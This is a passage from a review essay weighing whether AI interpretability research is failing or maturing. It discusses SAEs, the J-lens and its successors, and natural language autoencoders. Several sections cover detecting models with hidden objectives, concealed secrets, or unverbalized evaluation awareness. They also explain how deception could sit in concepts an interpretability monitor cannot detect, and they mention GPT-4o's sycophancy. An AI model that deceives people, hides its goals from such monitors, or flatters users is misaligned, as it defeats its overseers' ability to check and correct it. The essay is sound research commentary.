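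The researchers also propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, while the human experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21. The agent averaged close to zero on most tasks. The test avoids treating human labels as the truth, but an agent that reproduced the experts' grouping from memory would still score well. Evaluators also need to test what the model has memorized, or use circuits that nobody has published.

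### Incentives, and a reply to the critics

Evidence about incentives consists mostly of researchers' accounts of their own field. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found both partly right, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that many useful checks, such as failed replications and small counterexamples, never become papers because they do not fit the format, and end up in forum threads, chat servers and private messages instead. They propose a public platform where review continues after publication and gradually produces shared guidelines. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

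Chris Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench* and helped develop distributed alignment search, blames fashion as well. In his account, the field converged on SAEs in 2024 although they had no record of practical success, and negative results had little influence until prominent SAE researchers began to express doubts. He thinks the lack of shared benchmarks lets well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while others struggle to get noticed. Potts works on competing methods, so he has a stake in the debate.

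Potts nevertheless rejects the idea that interpretability is in worse shape than the rest of AI. He thinks its researchers agonise more over their methods and minor setbacks than researchers in any other part of AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Those researchers declared no crisis when reports suggested that some supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and they continued to make progress. Potts would like other fields to be more introspective too. His comparison is an impression, but the audits cannot refute it because they covered only interpretability and explainable AI.

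## Whether the record points to failure or to a maturing science

Critics and defenders of interpretability accept that many early claims were too strong. They disagree about what correcting those claims implies for the next method.

### The case for failure

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that interpretability results regularly cause excitement and then fail to last. It calls the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent" and recommends planning on the assumption that the approach will fail. The table compares its main examples with the original studies.

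| Example | The essay's criticism | What the original study found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Doubtful reliability and usefulness | Synthetic images helped people predict what activates a unit, but ordinary photographs helped more |
| Saliency maps | Maps barely change when layers are randomised | True of guided backpropagation, but gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change |
| Neurons in BERT | A neuron's apparent meaning vanished in another dataset | Accurate, though these "neurons" were coordinates of embeddings, not hidden units |
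| Chinchilla circuit | Only a partial explanation, after months of work | Accurate about the partial explanation, but patching did work on a model of that size |
| Sparse autoencoders | Worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests | Accurate, and the baseline was a probe on the same model's activations |

The list is mostly accurate, but it extends a finding about some saliency maps to all of them. It still doesn't justify the word "nonexistent", because synthetic images did help people, and probes, which the list omits, have since gone into use in Gemini.

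The essay favors representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. In *AxBench*, a simple method of this kind, the difference between average activations, detected concepts very well but steered models much less effectively than prompting did. If losing to a simple baseline counts against SAEs, it should count against this method too.

The essay also gives a theoretical argument that no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture what a leading model does, because the model's weights take up terabytes. Shortening an explanation removes rare cases first, and those are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour, which may depend on a small part of the model. The objection still applies when an auditor wants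 to rule out behaviours that nobody has seen yet.

### The case for a maturing science

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Complete access to a network makes experiments much easier, but the explanation may still be long.

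Potts also lists improvements that came from studying networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of language model. But he counts informal analysis as interpretability, and by that standard most careful engineering would qualify. His examples show that studying networks is useful, but they don't show that the disputed methods are useful.

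He concedes that he has no success story on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to diagnose or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

A better argument for maturation is that corrections have left researchers with tests they can reuse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik et al., 2025) compared its new dictionary method on trained and randomised language models and reported a difference, without waiting for a critic to run this control. But researchers had known about the control since 2018, and many sparse autoencoder papers omitted it. Madsen and colleagues warn that each new approach brings a risk of taking faithfulness for granted.

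### The case for partial tools

In Wiblin's interview, Nanda describes his change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding in time. He thinks detecting most of a model's concepts most of the time would still help, provided developers also use other safeguards.

How much an imperfect interpretability tool would help depends on which concepts it misses. Suppose a tool can detect 90% of concepts and catches each of those 90% of the time. If a plan to deceive people involves a detectable concept that comes up three times, and the misses are independent, the tool would miss it all three times in only 1 of 1,000 cases. If the concept is among the undetectable 10%, the tool would never find it, however often it comes up. Wiblin raises the same worry, that deception could be in the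 part nobody understands.

Nanda gives fact editing as an example of a result that people read too much into. An edit that seems to replace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may only add a much stronger signal for Rome. If someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome". The experiment taught researchers something about how models use facts, but a developer would be wrong to think such an edit had deleted dangerous knowledge.

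### What the lists of successes and failures can show

The AI Frontiers essay lists methods that disappointed people, and Potts lists work that succeeded. Neither list gives a success rate. To estimate one, someone would have to track every method introduced in a given year, whether or not it became famous.

The failures are not independent either. Feature visualisation, readings of BERT neurons and the labelling of SAE latents all assume that whatever activates a unit most strongly reveals its meaning. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Starting with no opinion about the chance that a new method will last, Laplace's rule of succession puts that chance after *n* failures in a row at:

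$$P(\text{next method lasts}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Five independent failures give 1/7, or about 14%. If all five came from one mistaken assumption, they are closer to a single failure, which gives 1/3. The calculation is crude, partly because most of these methods remained somewhat useful. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates*.

### Brain imaging and psychology

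Other sciences have had to fix their methods in similar ways. Brain-imaging studies now routinely correct for the large number of locations they test, which the dead-salmon scan showed was necessary. In 2016, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson found that some common corrections gave false-positive rates of up to 70% where researchers expected 5%.

In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies in 2015. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Reformers promoted larger samples, open data and preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. Some journals also began to accept papers based on the plan alone. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

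Both fields survived with more modest claims, so a long series of corrections doesn't mean that a field is hopeless. It doesn't show that interpretability will recover either, because psychologists had to change how they published as well as find errors. Interpretability researchers can rerun the same network with a single activation changed, which is a large advantage. But the systems they study change every few months, a problem brain researchers don't have.

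### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a new method on 6 July 2026. The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

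Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The derivative measures how a small change there affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. $W_U$ is the model's matrix for turning final activations into word scores.

They conclude that models keep a small set of concepts available for reasoning and report, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing. They acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of a model's layers. The identifiability problem also arises here, because there are more word directions than dimensions and so an activation has no unique breakdown into words.

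Anthropic also published invited commentaries, including one by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose questions led to changes in the paper while it was being written. Nanda also wrote a commentary, and he and two colleagues replicated several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he discusses a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Replacing "France" inside the model changes the answer, but perhaps only because the directions for France and Paris overlap. Anthropic's experiments count against that explanation, because in the relevant layers, replacing the intermediate step worked better than replacing the answer. On some of Nanda's Qwen prompts, the two replacements worked about equally well. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and report false ones, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses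 than for confirming them.

The first improvements came quickly. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that the noise in early layers came from the lens and not from the model, so they changed how the lens passes gradients backwards, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. Deleting the R-lens directions also hurt the models' answers more than deleting the J-lens directions in nearly all cases, so the change did more than make the lens output easier to read. The smallest models showed no benefit.

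Some older versions of relevance propagation failed the random-weights control. The proof of that failure relies on a positive-only rule that the R-lens does not use, but running the control on the R-lens would still be worthwhile.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported in October that some positions in the text had been corrupting the J-lens average. Their J++ lens computes separate averages for different groups of activations, gives little weight to the groups with poor output, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens. But removing output that looks wrong could also remove real but unexpected concepts, which are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

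Tests of the lens as a detector have been less encouraging. One reader of Nanda's review used it to find cases where a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 against 0.690 for a word-frequency baseline, a smaller improvement than the reader had required in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a test model would emit a particular marker. Anthropic's word list gave a median AUROC of 0.531, close to chance, and a longer list gave 0.717. *J-Lens*, a beginner's failed replication on GPT-2, is weaker evidence because it used small models on which an older, simpler lens is known to work unusually well.

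### Explanations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of latents with ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation *h* in words. Another, the reconstructor, sees only those words and tries to recover *h*. Both start from summaries that Claude wrote of what a model might be thinking, and then train to minimise:

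$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbaliser}(h)) \rVert^2$$

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user's first language as Russian early on. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Here a short explanation did help with a rare case in a leading model, and the training data confirmed the explanation.

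In an auditing game, agents with the autoencoder found the root cause of a model's hidden objective without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no reliable help. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which may have raised the autoencoder's score. When agents could search only the pretraining data, this worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

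The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For example, the description of a passage about Korean history might include a particular king the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur at several positions more than those that appear once.

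Nothing in the training objective requires a description to be true. If each activation had its own false description, a reconstructor that learned the pairs could recover every activation perfectly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early natural language autoencoder by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares the problem to people's accounts of their own behaviour, which can differ from the process that produced it.

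*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) tested this by starting one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions. After training, it reproduced 68% of the variation in the activations, almost as much as the 70% for one that started normally, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The model was small and had little training data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible. Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 steps.

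Part of this failure is old, because good reconstruction had already proved to be poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features. But a fluent description can also include a detailed falsehood, such as an invented king, which a saliency map cannot. Readers have no easy way to spot such a falsehood, especially when it concerns the model's thoughts rather than the text.

Later work has begun to test the method on cases with known answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether the method's descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English.

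### Predictions that can be checked

If the case for failure is right, new versions of the J-lens and natural language autoencoders will keep producing good examples but will not beat simpler methods at finding faults that nobody planted. The J-lens detection results so far fit this prediction. The Russian replies are a single counterexample, and nobody compared the autoencoder with a direct search of the training data in that case.

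If the field is maturing, later versions of a method should produce fewer false claims on cases with known answers, and their developers should publish controls from the start. The R-lens and J++ lens are early evidence for this. Critics also responded to the new methods within months, whereas they took about four years to show that some saliency maps did not depend on the model's weights. Part of that speed may be due to coding agents, which make any method easier to check. Nanda found that one could reproduce the J-lens fairly well from the paper.

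Nanda's middle view implies that both tools will keep producing useful leads that people must confirm in other ways. This view fits the results of 2026 best, but almost any mixture of successes and errors would fit it. To test it more strictly, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same model and the same amount of time, let only one group use the tools, and count the real faults and false leads each group finds.

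Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more definite forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years. It is too early to judge that forecast, which runs to between 2030 and 2035. He also gave a nearer goal for Anthropic, that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

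Published results up to December 2026 fall well short of that goal. In *AuditBench*, agents with the best tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of attempts, and that tool did not read activations. Anthropic's autoencoders have found real faults before a model's release, but their developers still advise users to check the output. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, about 13 months are left. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether the goal has been met, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has, and planted ones may be easier to find.
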